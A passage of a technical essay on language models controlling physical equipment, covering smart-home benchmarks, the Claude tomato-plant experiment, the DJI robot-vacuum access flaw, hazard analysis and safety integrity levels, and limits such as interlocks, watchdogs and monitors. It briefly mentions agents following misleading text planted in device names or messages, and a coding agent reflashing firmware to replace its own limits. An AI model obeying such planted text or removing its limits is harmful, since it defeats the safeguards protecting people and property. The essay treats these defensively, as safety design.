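| Complaint to interpret | 44 | 44 | 80 | 50 |
| Action at a set time | 50 | 12 | 60 | 100 |
| Action when a device finishes | 46 | 34 | 72 | 92 |
| Two devices timed together | 34 | 32 | 56 | 44 |

GPT-5.1 detected every contradiction in requests for an action at a set time, while GPT-4.1 missed most of them. When users made vague complaints that no device in the home could fix, even GPT-5.1 responded properly only half the time.

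#### Automations that fire later

In both simulators, models scored lowest, or close to it, on requests that take effect later. One *SMH-Bench* task is to turn off a light in the foyer and set the volume of a screen once nobody has moved in the kitchen for fifteen minutes. The best score on such tasks was 70.7%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro in the one-go setting. GPT-5.4 did worse with access to the home (49.3%) than without it (65.3%), so being able to look things up does not solve the problem.

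An automation is a small control program. The model writes the rule, and the home runs it later without the model and probably without anyone watching. Seo and colleagues found that this largely removes the feedback that models rely on. When GPT-4.1 gives direct commands in the wrong order, such as setting an air conditioner's fan speed before turning the unit on, the simulator returns an error and the model tries again. More than 40 percent of the successful direct-command episodes included such a recovery. When the model schedules a command, it only gets confirmation that the home has stored it. If the command fails at six the next morning, the model receives no error. Real platforms work in much the same way, since nobody can know in advance what state the air conditioner will be in at six.

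Seo and colleagues then tried to fix this by telling the model to review its schedule before and after it ran. The model corrected at most 18.5% of its failures on actions tied to a device finishing, and none where two devices had to be timed together. When the system instead told the model immediately that its scheduled commands had failed, it recovered in 55 to 67% of cases. The model could often fix a fault once told about it but rarely found one alone, as was also true of the weaker models that wrote ESP32 firmware. The researchers suggest running a new schedule in a fast simulation before the home accepts it, which is probably more trouble than it is worth for a foyer light, but not for an oven.

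#### Noticing that something is wrong

If a model's main advantage is handling unforeseen events, it first has to notice them. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,400 records of homes, half normal and half with a fault or hazard. Some are snapshots, such as a heater and an air conditioner running against each other. Others are sequences of events, such as a humidifier running while the humidity keeps falling.

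| | Snapshots: faults found | Snapshots: false alarms | Sequences: faults found | Sequences: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 29.7% | 79.8% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5 | 68.9% | 5.5% | 48.8% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6% | 47.2% | 91.0% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 41.8% | 59.0% | 40.0% |

The false-alarm columns give the share of normal records that a model reported as abnormal, and in a real home nearly all records are normal. A model that checks the house every half hour makes 48 checks a day. On a day when nothing is wrong, it would raise two or three false alarms at GPT-5's rate for snapshots and about 14 at Gemini 3 Pro's. If the alarms are only sent as messages, the owner will soon stop reading them, and if the model acts on them, it will repeatedly switch off devices that are working properly.

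Models were also poor at identifying faulty devices. Zou and colleagues divided the number of devices the model named correctly by the number of distinct devices in its list and the true list combined. If only the humidifier is broken and the model names the humidifier and the heater, it scores 0.5. The best average was 0.49 for snapshots and 0.37 for sequences. GPT-5 wrote some of the normal records, and the researchers made the faults by editing normal records, so real faults may look different. Still, faults that develop over time, like the stuck level sensor, were clearly harder to catch than faults visible in a single snapshot.

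Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested how models respond to failures such as a power cut, a lost cloud service or two sensors that disagree. No model reached an F1 score of 50%. I wouldn't rely on this result, because the test had only 25 cases and hardly separated the models. Without tuning, Grok scored 47.0% and the much weaker Gemma 2 scored 41.2%, although they were 52 points apart on the mixed requests. A model may also lose points for a sensible response that differs from the expected list of commands.

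All of these tests involve requests and readings made in good faith. But an agent that controls devices may also read messages, web pages or device names, and may treat misleading text in them as an instruction.

### A tomato plant and 7,000 vacuum cleaners

In the best-known case of live control by a language model, Martin DeVido, a developer in Boise, Idaho, put Claude in charge of a tomato plant named Sol in an indoor grow tent. According to *Claude is growing a tomato plant*, a blog post by the software developer Dries Buytaert, Claude read the temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and soil moisture about every half hour, looked at the plant through a camera, and decided whether to run the grow light, heat mat, fan or water pump. A typical decision was to give 200 millilitres of water. Anthropic's summary of DeVido's talk at a developer event, *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026),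 reports that Claude kept the plant alive for 100 days with "zero human intervention".

A hundred days of readings would overflow any model's working memory. *CLAUDE + SOL*, by DeVido (@d33v33d0), describes the tool he built to handle this. At the end of each cycle, Claude summarised what it had observed and done and set its next wake-up time. The software deleted everything else from the cycle. Claude therefore decided how long the plant would go unobserved, and it knew about the past mostly from its own notes. If a note recorded 200 millilitres of water but the pump had jammed, only the next moisture reading could reveal the error.

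The system crashed once, on day 30 according to Anthropic's summary. *Sol, the tomato grown by an AI*, a second-hand account, gives the date as day 34 and adds more detail. A programming error on the Arduino board crashed the whole system, and when Claude came back online, the devices were off and the plant was wilting after 14 hours in the dark. Claude turned on the light, heat mat and fan and watered the plant, which recovered. The summary of the talk also lists a "guardian daemon", a background program for recovering safely from failures, but doesn't state whether DeVido had it before the crash.

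The fault was in ordinary firmware, not in one of Claude's decisions. The plant was somewhat lucky that the fault left everything off, because a tomato can last for hours that way. A pump or heat mat stuck on for 14 hours could have been worse, and the tank would have overflowed in the first minute. Half-hourly decisions suit a plant in soil because very little happens to it in half an hour.

Sol shows that a general-purpose model can do this job for 100 days, but not how reliably. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 percent, and a plant that died in week three would have attracted far less attention. There was also no second plant on a timer and a moisture switch for comparison, and it might have done equally well. The claim that nobody intervened comes from DeVido, who has an interest in the story. Semafor's *Claude grows tomatoes and crypto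 pays for it* reports that fans of the plant created a cryptocurrency worth about $1 million that funds his work.

In the other case, which became public in February 2026, a person gave the commands. Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. TechSpot reports that he wrote a remote-control app with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. To reach the vacuum, the app had to log in to DJI's servers with a token that proved he owned it. The servers accepted the token as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*. He could see through their cameras, listen through their microphones and command them. He reported the fault instead of exploiting it.

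DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* calls the cause a "backend validation issue", which also affected some of its power stations. The company says it discovered the fault during a routine review in late January, before two researchers reported it, and found no evidence of data misuse.

The app did what Azdoufal wanted, and one written by hand with the same token would have reached the same vacuums, so this was not a failure of AI-written code. He might not have got that far without the coding agent, but one case can't settle that. The case does show that a command meant for one device can reach thousands when the ownership check fails. If the app had contained a simple bug, such as sending "start" to every device on its list, a harmless experiment in one living room would have set off vacuums in 24 countries. Reviewing the app's code would not have revealed that it could reach other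 people's vacuums, because the missing check was on DJI's servers. DJI fixed it there without the owners having to do anything.

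## Hazard analysis, safety functions and the standing of AI-written code

Safety engineers start from the harm and work back to the commands that could cause it, because reading a program line by line doesn't show which of its mistakes could hurt somebody. They then decide how much protection the plant needs against its controller, whether a person or an AI wrote the program.

### Hazards and safety functions

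Most of the vocabulary of hazard analysis and safety functions comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety equipment. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), repeats the main definitions. Harm is injury to people, or damage to human health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, so a safe plant can still have some risk.

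Suppose the water tank stands above an electrical cabinet that a technician sometimes opens. The hazard is that the tank could overflow. The risk depends on how often that happens, how often the cabinet is open at the time, and how badly the technician could be hurt.

Moving the cabinet to another room would remove the hazard. The IEC 61508 series ranks design changes like this above protective devices, and protective devices above warnings. If the cabinet has to stay, the tank needs a safety function for this event, such as a cut-off that stops the pump at 1.7 m whatever the controller does.

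Stopping the pump is safe for the cabinet, but if the tank also supplies cooling water to a machine, a pump that stays off can be dangerous too.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Nancy Leveson, who reconstructed the Therac-25 accidents with Clark Turner, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding such dangers in both directions. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps. The analyst lists the losses and hazards, draws the controllers and what each of them controls, finds the unsafe control actions, and then works out what could cause them.

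A control action can be unsafe in four ways. For the tank, assume that the machine draws 2 litres a second and that the pump should start when the level falls to 0.2 m:

| Command to run the pump | Example on the tank | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The pump stays off although the level is below 0.2 m and the machine is running | No cooling water |
| Given wrongly | The pump starts although the level is already 1.5 m or more | Overflow |
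| Wrong time or order | The pump starts more than 50 seconds after the level has fallen to 0.2 m | No cooling water |
| Wrong duration | The pump starts correctly but gets its stop command more than 26 seconds after the level passes 1.5 m | Overflow |

The machine needs 50 seconds to draw the last 100 litres. The 26 seconds come from the tank's process safety time with the machine switched off. When the program's two lines are swapped, holding down the start button can cause either kind of overflow, depending on whether the operator presses it before or after the water reaches 1.5 m.

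Each entry includes a context, such as a level that is already at 1.5 m. Leveson and Thomas insist on this because engineers would never build in a command that was always unsafe. The analyst then rewrites each entry as a constraint on the controller. The last row becomes "the controller must stop the pump within 26 seconds after the level passes 1.5 m". An engineer can include these constraints in the request to a language model and also give them to a model checker as properties to check. The rows about cooling water are easy to forget, but they rule out a program that never starts the pump.

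The search for causes covers more than the program. The pump may run too long because the code is wrong, the level sensor has stuck, or the relay's contacts have welded together.

Accidents sometimes happen even though every part behaves as designed. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. The sensors in its legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected this, but the software requirements didn't mention it. The software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface, so in STPA's terms the command to run the engines ended too soon.

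According to the handbook, in every comparison STPA found everything that older methods found, and more. The method's developers, who also teach it, wrote the handbook, and the introduction gives no figures from the comparisons, so this is weak evidence that STPA is better. The table is still useful because it makes the analyst consider commands that never come. But STPA doesn't calculate probabilities, so it can't show whether one float switch is enough for the tank.

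### How often the cut-off may fail

IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions. If the plant needs a safety function no more than once a year, the level limits the probability that the function fails when needed. If the plant needs it more often, the level limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

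| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose that the controller overfills the tank once in two years, and that the owner would tolerate one overflow in 1,000 years. The cut-off's permitted probability of failure is then

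0.001 per year ÷ 0.5 per year = 0.002

The cut-off may fail at most 2 times in 1,000 demands, which is in the band for SIL 2. The engineer has to specify the 0.002 to the supplier as well as SIL 2, because a cut-off at the weak end of the band fails once in 100 demands, and the tank would then overflow once in 200 years.

A cut-off can jam without anyone noticing, so its probability of failure depends partly on how often somebody tests it. If it jams once in 100 years on average and is tested every year, it stays jammed for an average of six months before a test reveals the fault. It is then out of action 0.5 percent of the time, a probability of 0.005, which is too high. With a test every four months, the average falls to two months and the probability to about 0.0017, which is low enough.

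An alarm at 1.6 m would earn no credit in this calculation because it would sound 10 seconds after the missed stop, leaving only 16 seconds for somebody to hear it, understand it and reach the switch. If the tank took half an hour to overflow, a trained operator with a separate alarm might earn some credit. Analysts commonly assume that such a response fails at least one time in ten. At one in ten, the cut-off could fail in 2 percent of demands, and SIL 1 would be enough. The alarm would need its own sensor, because an alarm that relied on the controller's stuck sensor would not sound.

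IEC 61508 also limits how reliable an engineer can claim the controller is. If a control system was not developed as safety equipment, the engineer can't claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 11 years. Even at that rate, the tank would need a cut-off that fails in no more than about 1 percent of demands.

#### A controller that errs ten times a year

Now suppose that the owner replaces the program with a worse one, which overfills the tank ten times a year. The same division gives

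0.001 per year ÷ 10 per year = 0.0001

This is twenty times stricter than before and would be at the very edge of SIL 3 in the same column of the table. But with ten demands a year, IEC 61508 uses the other column, which lists dangerous failures per hour. One dangerous failure in 1,000 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is again SIL 2, though close to SIL 3.

The level has the same name as before, but the old cut-off is no longer good enough. The controller now needs it about every five weeks, while the tests are four months apart. If the errors come at random times, a jammed cut-off will cause an overflow before the next test in about 7 cases out of 10. The tank would therefore overflow about once in 140 years. To get back to once in 1,000 years, the owner could buy a cut-off that jams a tenth as often, test the old one every week, or repair the program. Repairing the program is probably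 the cheapest. The quality of the control code matters even with a reliable cut-off, because the cut-off has to work each time an error in that code occurs.

#### One author for both

These calculations all assume that the cut-off is no more likely to fail on the day the controller fails than on any other day. That is reasonable when the controller is a program and the cut-off is a mechanical float switch, but much less so when both are programs written by the same AI model.

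For example, the model might write both programs for a 3.3 V reference voltage on a 5 V board, the same scaling error as in the seed-tray heater. Both programs would then read only 66 percent of the true level, even with separate sensors. When the water reaches the rim at 1.8 m, both would read about 1.19 m, so neither the controller, set to act at 1.5 m, nor the cut-off, set to act at 1.7 m, would have acted.

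Let *s* be the share of the controller's errors that disable the cut-off as well. With one error in two years, the overflow rate per year is

0.5 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.002)

If *s* is 1 percent, the tank overflows about once in 170 years. If it is 10 percent, the tank overflows about once in 20 years, and the cut-off's own reliability hardly matters. Nobody has a good estimate of *s* for two programs written by the same model, but the gripper program and its checks contained the same misreading, which suggests that *s* isn't zero. Using another model for the cut-off might help, though both models could still misread the same ambiguous sentence. Engineers call such shared failures common cause failures, and IEC has added requirements on them to the hardware part of the coming edition of IEC 61508.

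### Why a failure rate is not enough for software

Float switches rust and jam at unpredictable times, but a manufacturer with records of thousands of them can say how often they fail. A program's failures, by contrast, are systematic. By ISO/IEC's definition, systematic failures follow deterministically from a cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar can remove them. For example, the tank program with its two lines swapped fails every time the operator holds the button down at 1.5 m.

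An analyst can estimate the rate of such a fault by counting how often its trigger occurs. If an operator holds the button at the wrong moment once in two years, the tank overfills once in two years. But this rate depends more on the operator than on the program. A new operator who holds the button down more often could raise it to once a day, much as fuses on the Therac-20 in Chicago blew more often with each new class of students.

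Engineers can also use tests to estimate how often the cut-off program fails. After about 1,500 demands without a failure, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that the program fails on no more than 2 in 1,000 demands. A simulator could run that many in an afternoon. However, the result applies only to conditions like those in the tests. If nobody thought to simulate a loose sensor wire, the 1,500 successes don't show how the program would respond to one.

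The standard therefore requires evidence about how people developed the software, in addition to a failure rate. *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, explains that IEC 61508 names 16 desirable properties of safety software, such as completeness, predictability and freedom from common cause faults. Developers follow more than 200 requirements for specifying, designing, testing and changing the software, and the properties should emerge as a result rather than being built in one by one. The post calls the outcome systematic capability and treats it as separate from the probability of failure. A SIL 2 cut-off that contains software needs both systematic capability and a low enough probability of failure, so a reliable relay can't compensate for poorly developed software.

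The post ends by asking whether developers can still produce this evidence when AI generates the software, but doesn't answer. Some of the evidence seems no harder to produce than before, because developers can check a finished program for simplicity or measure whether it responds in time regardless of who wrote it. Evidence of other properties, such as the traceable closure of issues, depends on records from development. After writing the code, a language model can write a full set of design documents in minutes, but they would describe a process that never took place.

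#### Coding standards

A check against a coding standard is one of the easier kinds of evidence to obtain. These standards forbid constructs that a programming language allows but that often lead to mistakes, and a tool can find most violations automatically. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five free chatbots for checksum code that complied fully with MISRA C++, a standard for critical systems. None of the programs complied. They were only 52 to 69 lines long, and the checking tool found 13 to 67 violations in each.

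These numbers are a poor measure of danger. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but didn't compile. In ChatGPT's program, 12 of the 18 violations came from a single line of test data, and ChatGPT corrected another one when asked. Umer also gave each model only one attempt, and the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. A coding agent that runs the checking tool could probably remove most violations today. A program with no violations could still be dangerous, since stopping the pump at 15 m instead of 1.5 m breaks no coding rule.

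### What the standards say about AI

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI, all of which could occur on the tank:

- AI works inside a safety function. For instance, an image model watches the water through a camera and stops the pump.
- A safety function without AI protects equipment that an AI controls, such as a float switch on a tank whose pump a language model runs live.
- AI helps to design and develop a safety function. For instance, a language model writes the program for the cut-off.

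The report also grades how closely the AI is involved. Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system, and level B covers AI used only to develop such a system. At level C the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D it is separate enough to have no effect. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act. A language model that runs the pump badly does this when it raises the demands on the float switch from one every two years to ten a year.

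Using a language model to write the ordinary tank program doesn't clearly fit any of the three uses, because the finished controller contains no AI and isn't a safety function. This gap is less important because the cut-off calculation counts the program's errors as demands on the cut-off, whether a person or the model made them.

TR 5469 sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards did not yet deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbade it. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it, according to the proposal for Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. In the latest recorded step, ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the committee draft of Part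 3 on 11 April 2026. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the scope of Part 1 extends the third use, designing and developing safety functions, to include verifying them, which would cover a model that writes the tests for a cut-off.

IEC 61508 is also about to change. Voting on Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's entry for the new edition (2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new Part 1 clarifies how AI relates to the standard's scope, but mostly refers readers to outside guidance. The railway sector is being cautious. The catalogue summary of *Railway Applications*, a 2026 draft amendment to the sector's software standard, concentrates on using AI for non-safety-critical software and for tasks such as organising requirements and drafting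 documents.

### Qualify the tool or verify its output

Developers have always used software to write software, and IEC 61508 has rules for these tools too. The 2010 edition puts them in three classes according to the damage that a faulty tool could do:

- T1 tools produce nothing that can contribute to the running program. The standard counts text editors among them.
- T2 tools test or check a program. A faulty one can miss a mistake but can't introduce one.
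- T3 tools produce output that can contribute to the running program, as a compiler does.

By these definitions, a language model that writes the cut-off's code is a T3 tool, and one that only writes tests for it is T2. If an engineer reads every line before accepting it, the model could arguably be treated as a text editor. That argument is fair for a dozen lines, but it gets weaker as the program gets longer and the engineer starts to skim. IEC's draft of the software part, prEN IEC 61508-3 (2025), has a new binding annex on confidence in such tools. It classifies each tool in the context of its use, so the same model could be in different classes on two projects.

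For a T3 tool, the 2010 edition calls for validation tests and a record of successful use as evidence that the tool does what its documentation describes. Without this evidence, developers need effective measures against faults that the tool may have caused. Developers who use AI-written code can therefore either qualify the model or verify each program it writes.

Qualification works for compilers because the definition of a programming language determines what any compiled program must do. Testers can check thousands of results against that definition, and a company can keep the same version of the compiler for ten years. No such definition exists for the request "stop the pump at 1.5 m". The right code depends on the pump, the sensor and the wiring, and the model may write something different next time. Suppliers also replace their models every few months. A company could solve both problems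 by freezing an open-weight model and switching off its randomness, but it would still have no definition to check the output against.

A model's high average accuracy is a good reason to choose it, but the plant's engineer can't tell from that average whether a particular program is correct. If a model wrote 999 correct programs out of 1,000, the plant that received the other one would have a program that fails whenever the condition that triggers its fault occurs.

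Verifying every output takes repeated work, but a proof or test result applies to the program that will actually run. The checker still needs qualification as a T2 tool. This is easier than qualifying a language model, because a checker can have a fixed version and an exact definition of what it should find. The difficulty is then to state the properties correctly, which SemaPLC's tests showed that experts often fail to do. The tests also showed that a checker may not reach a decision about a program with a timer.

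*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) offers a useful way to judge individual cases, classifying uses of language models in safety engineering by how independently the model works, how much its output matters and how easily people can see what is in that output. A cut-off matters a great deal, but it can be a dozen lines long with two or three properties to verify, so it is easy to inspect. Verification is clearly the better route there. For a controller of several thousand lines, neither route is convincing at the moment, and the effort is better spent on a cut-off that doesn't depend on that controller.

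### FORGE

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a serious attempt at verifying each output. Their system, FORGE, published in June, has a model write a controller in Java and then works through these steps:

1. Conversion programs turn the Java code into a state machine, a model of the controller's modes and the transitions between them, and produce input for three verification tools.
2. Dafny checks that each transition meets its stated conditions. FDR4 searches the whole state machine for deadlocks, in which nothing more can happen, and for endless internal loops. Isabelle tries to prove that every mode has a way to continue and that stated rules always hold.
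3. FORGE translates any failure into an instruction about the Java code, and the model edits the program.

The developer never has to read the formal models. Wei and colleagues tested FORGE with Claude Opus 4.8 on a small ground robot, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for gas leaks:

| | Requirements | Lines of Java | Verified without feedback | Verified with feedback | Rounds needed |
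|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot | 23 | 221 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 2 |
| Underwater vehicle | 51 | 613 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 2–3 |
| Gas-leak robot | 81 | 618 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 2–3 |

The conversions and proofs took less than 15 minutes per run, not counting the time the model spent writing. In another 15 runs, the model received compiler errors and the results of other preliminary checks, but no results from the verification tools. All 15 programs passed the preliminary checks, but each failed at least one of the three verification tools. Compiler feedback alone was therefore not enough, which agrees with what Chen and colleagues found for PLC programs.

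The result of zero in 30 is less serious than it looks. All ten first attempts at the ground robot used a name that clashed with a reserved word in the verification tools, and all ten at the gas-leak robot failed to compile. One fault that only Isabelle found was a final mode with no way to continue, which Wei and colleagues describe as benign in the Java program. Some of the feedback therefore helped the model satisfy the tools without removing any danger.

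A more serious limit is that FORGE derives Dafny's conditions from the Java code that the model has just written. A separate check confirms that each requirement has some code meant to implement it, but as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, this catches missing implementations, not incorrect ones. On the tank, a program that stopped the pump at 15 m instead of 1.5 m could probably pass, because the wrong number would appear in both the code and the condition. The proofs show that a controller is consistent and never gets stuck. To show that it also protects the cabinet, somebody would have to supply the 1.5 m figure independently, for example from the STPA table.

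The conversion programs are a weak point too. Nobody has yet proved that the state machine means the same as the Java code, or qualified the chain of tools under a safety standard. Wei and colleagues therefore present the results as evidence for an engineer to review. They tested only one family of models, on three robots that suit their modelling method, and in a restricted form of Java. The tank's PLC would need a version for Structured Text.

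### Human programmers are not qualified tools either

Engineers make mistakes, nobody validates them against a specification, and two engineers given the same task will write different programs. If plants accept their code anyway, it may seem unfair to demand more of a model, especially when no benchmark has shown that engineers do better under the same conditions.

The objection is right that a correct cut-off program is just as safe if a model wrote it, and an AI-written program with a good proof deserves more trust than a handwritten one that nobody tested. But safety standards have never accepted human-written code just because of who wrote it. They require a written specification, reviews, tests and records, and they call for someone other than the programmer to do part of the checking. The third edition of IEC 61508 has more detailed competence requirements, and IEC has added levels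 of independence for those who verify and assess the work. Equal treatment would therefore mean putting AI-written code through the same checks, which is the second route.

Equal treatment is difficult in practice. A model can write in an hour what a reviewer needs a week to read, so the checks that caught an engineer's mistakes may become superficial. An engineer who has spent a month on a plant has also usually seen the equipment in person and may know that a tank's level sensor sticks in cold weather. A model has that information only if someone provides it.

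Independent checking is the hardest part to carry over to AI-written code. A second engineer who checks a program brings different experience and can ask the customer different questions. Checking it in a new conversation with the model that wrote it is much less independent.

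## Limits that hold whatever the AI does

A limit outside the control code works even if nobody has found the code's mistakes, so it makes up for some of the checking that AI-written code is unlikely to get. On the tank, such a limit can range from a simple pipe to a second controller that takes over the pump.

### Pipes, switches and interlocks

An overflow pipe just below a tank's rim, wide enough for 5 litres a second, carries surplus water to a drain without a sensor, power or program. Mechanical stops limit movement in the same way. For example, a steel pin that keeps a valve from opening more than halfway limits the flow whatever position the program commands.

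If there is no room for a pipe, an engineer can wire a float switch in series with the pump. The pump then runs only when both the controller's relay and the switch are closed. A switch that opens at 1.7 m keeps the peak level at 1.74 m.

If the switch is connected to an input of the controller, which would save some cable, it stops the pump only if the program handles it correctly. For example, if the line for the switch comes before the line for the start button in the program, an operator who holds the button down overrides the switch.

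An interlock blocks an action unless a stated condition holds. A press that can't start while its guard is open usually has one, wired in the same way as the float switch. An interlock can also be software, as long as the AI doesn't write it and can't bypass it. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that builds mirrors from alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon, each a few nanometres thick or less. A language model wrote the machine's recipes and could command devices only through them. The machine's control application applied its interlocks to the model's commands on the same path as commands from the operator panels. A separate PLC ran the vacuum system, and the workstation that executed the recipes could read the vacuum but not change it. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, but the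 paper lists 16 defects that the work exposed in the software around the model.

### Limits in firmware

A hard-wired switch has one fixed threshold. Firmware can enforce many limits at once, by checking each command before it reaches a pin.

The most basic check is whether a value falls within a permitted range. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a temperature of 72, meaning Fahrenheit, and a model that sends 72 to a device that works in Celsius. In Yang's system, a program between the model and the device compares every value with a list of permitted ranges, so a room thermostat with a range of 10 to 30 °C would never receive the 72. The model can also read each value's unit in the list, which should prevent most such mistakes. But the check only compares numbers. If a user meant 200 °F (93 °C) and the model sent 200, an oven with a range of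 50 to 250 °C would still receive it.

Yang used five models to test the system on a lamp. The system rejected only 11% of commands in the tests of out-of-range values and 6% in the tests of confused units, mostly because the models had already corrected the requests. For example, when asked for a brightness of 200, they usually sent 100. The check is therefore seldom needed, but it added no measurable delay.

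A rate limit controls how fast or how often an output can change. If the tank's pump can start only once every ten minutes, a program that would otherwise use up a relay's 100,000 switchings in 28 hours takes almost two years to do so. The limit has to apply only to starting the pump, because delaying a stop would make the tank overflow.

*Animus*, an open-source program for ESP32 boards by APUS227, adds a time limit. It lets a model switch devices over Wi-Fi, but only on pins the owner has listed, and all outputs start off before the network comes up. A hardware timer switches each output off after a set time, which is 5 seconds for a plant's water pump in the published example. On the tank, 5 seconds of pumping would raise the water by 5 cm, or 9 cm with the run-on. The listed safeguards don't include a limit on how often the pump can start, so a model that repeated the command every 5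 seconds could still flood the floor. To prevent that, the firmware would also need to limit the total pumping time per hour or per day.

The model can't change these limits by sending commands, because they are part of the firmware. But a coding agent that can upload new firmware over USB could replace them. For such an agent, the limits should be on a second chip that it can't program, or in the wiring.

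### Watchdogs

A program can also freeze while the pump is on. A watchdog is a hardware counter that restarts the microcontroller unless the program resets the counter in time. Suppose the tank program resets the counter on every pass and the watchdog allows 2 seconds between resets. If the program freezes just after a reading of 1.49 m, the microcontroller restarts within 2 seconds and the pump's pin switches to off. With the run-on, the water peaks at 1.55 m.

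The watchdog detects only that the program has stopped resetting the counter. A program with a reversed comparison still resets the counter on every pass while it overfills the tank. Programmers also sometimes put the reset in a timer routine, which keeps running after the main loop has frozen, so the watchdog never acts. Such a program compiles and behaves normally, but a tester can find the mistake by making the main loop hang on purpose and checking whether the pump stops.

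### Commands that expire

Many people with type 1 diabetes wear a pump that delivers insulin at a programmed background rate. Too little insulin causes harm over hours, while too much can kill. OpenAPS is an open-source program that runs on a small computer outside the pump, reads a glucose sensor about every five minutes and adjusts the pump's rate. It contains no machine learning, but its designers assumed that it might have bugs and lose contact with the pump, which are sensible assumptions about an AI controller too.

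The pump accepts two kinds of command. A bolus is a single extra dose. A temporary rate replaces the programmed rate for a set time, typically 30 minutes, and then the pump automatically returns to the programmed rate. Pumps limit the size of a bolus but generally not how often boluses can be given, so a bug that kept repeating the command could deliver a lethal amount. The original OpenAPS algorithm therefore used only temporary rates, because repeating one only restarts the timer. Loop, a similar app, also issues its temporary rates for 30 minutes, according to LoopKit.

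OpenAPS caps the temporary rate at the lowest of three values: the maximum set on the pump, three times the highest programmed rate of the day, and four times the current programmed rate. If the programmed rate is 1 unit an hour all day and the pump's maximum is 4, the cap is 3 units an hour. If OpenAPS sets this rate and immediately loses contact with the pump, the patient gets 1.5 units over the next half hour instead of 0.5, and then the pump returns to its normal program.

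Expiry doesn't help if the faulty program keeps renewing its command. If a bug ignored OpenAPS's own cap and ordered the highest rate all night, only the pump's maximum would limit it, and the patient would receive 24 units too much insulin over eight hours. OpenAPS's answer is that patients can always make up for excess insulin by eating fast-acting carbohydrates. That is reasonable for a patient who is awake, but a sleeping patient depends on an alarm or on a low maximum in the pump.

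A later version of OpenAPS does give small boluses after meals, which required several new checks. It reads the pump's dosing history, checks just before each dose that no other is under way, and gives at most a third of the insulin it calculates. Even if two OpenAPS computers dose the same patient at the same moment, the patient gets no more than two thirds of the calculated amount.

On the tank, each command to run the pump could expire after 2 seconds unless the controller renews it. This gives the same protection as the watchdog and also covers a broken cable between the controller and the pump. But a command has to last at least until the controller's next decision, so a model that decides once a minute needs commands that last 60 seconds. In that time the water can rise by 60 cm.

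Commands with a time limit are also easier to repeat safely. Penkov and colleagues point out that when a connection breaks, the sender may not know whether the machine carried out the last command, so their software automatically repeats only read requests. Sending "run for at most 2 seconds" twice is harmless, but repeating "add 50 litres" may not be.

### The latest moment to stop the pump

A monitor can give the AI more freedom than fixed limits on commands can, because it takes the state of the plant into account. It reads the level itself and intervenes only when waiting longer would make an overflow unavoidable.

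Let *L* be the level at a reading, *r* the fastest rate at which the water can rise, Δ the time until the next reading and *τ* the run-on. If the monitor lets the pump continue, the level can reach *L* + *r*Δ by the next reading. If it stops the pump then, the run-on adds *rτ*. The pump may therefore continue only if

*L* + *r* × (Δ + *τ*) < 1.80 m

With a reading every second and 4 seconds of run-on, the total delay is 5 seconds:

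*L* < 1.80 m − 0.01 m/s × 5 s = 1.75 m

At a reading of 1.749 m the pump continues. The next reading is 1.759 m, the monitor stops the pump, and the water peaks at 1.799 m. The same calculation gives lower stop levels for slower controllers:

| Time between readings | Time to answer | Run-on | Stop at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | – | 4 s | 1.75 m |
| 10 s | – | 4 s | 1.66 m |
| 60 s | – | 4 s | 1.16 m |
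| 60 s | 23 s | 4 s | 0.93 m |

A controller that reads the level once a minute has to stop the pump at 1.16 m, so it can't reliably fill the tank to 1.5 m. But the monitor can read the level more often than the controller does. The model that left the pump on at 1.49 m spilled 165 litres. With a monitor that read the level every second, it would still have overfilled the tank, to almost 1.80 m, but no water would have spilled.

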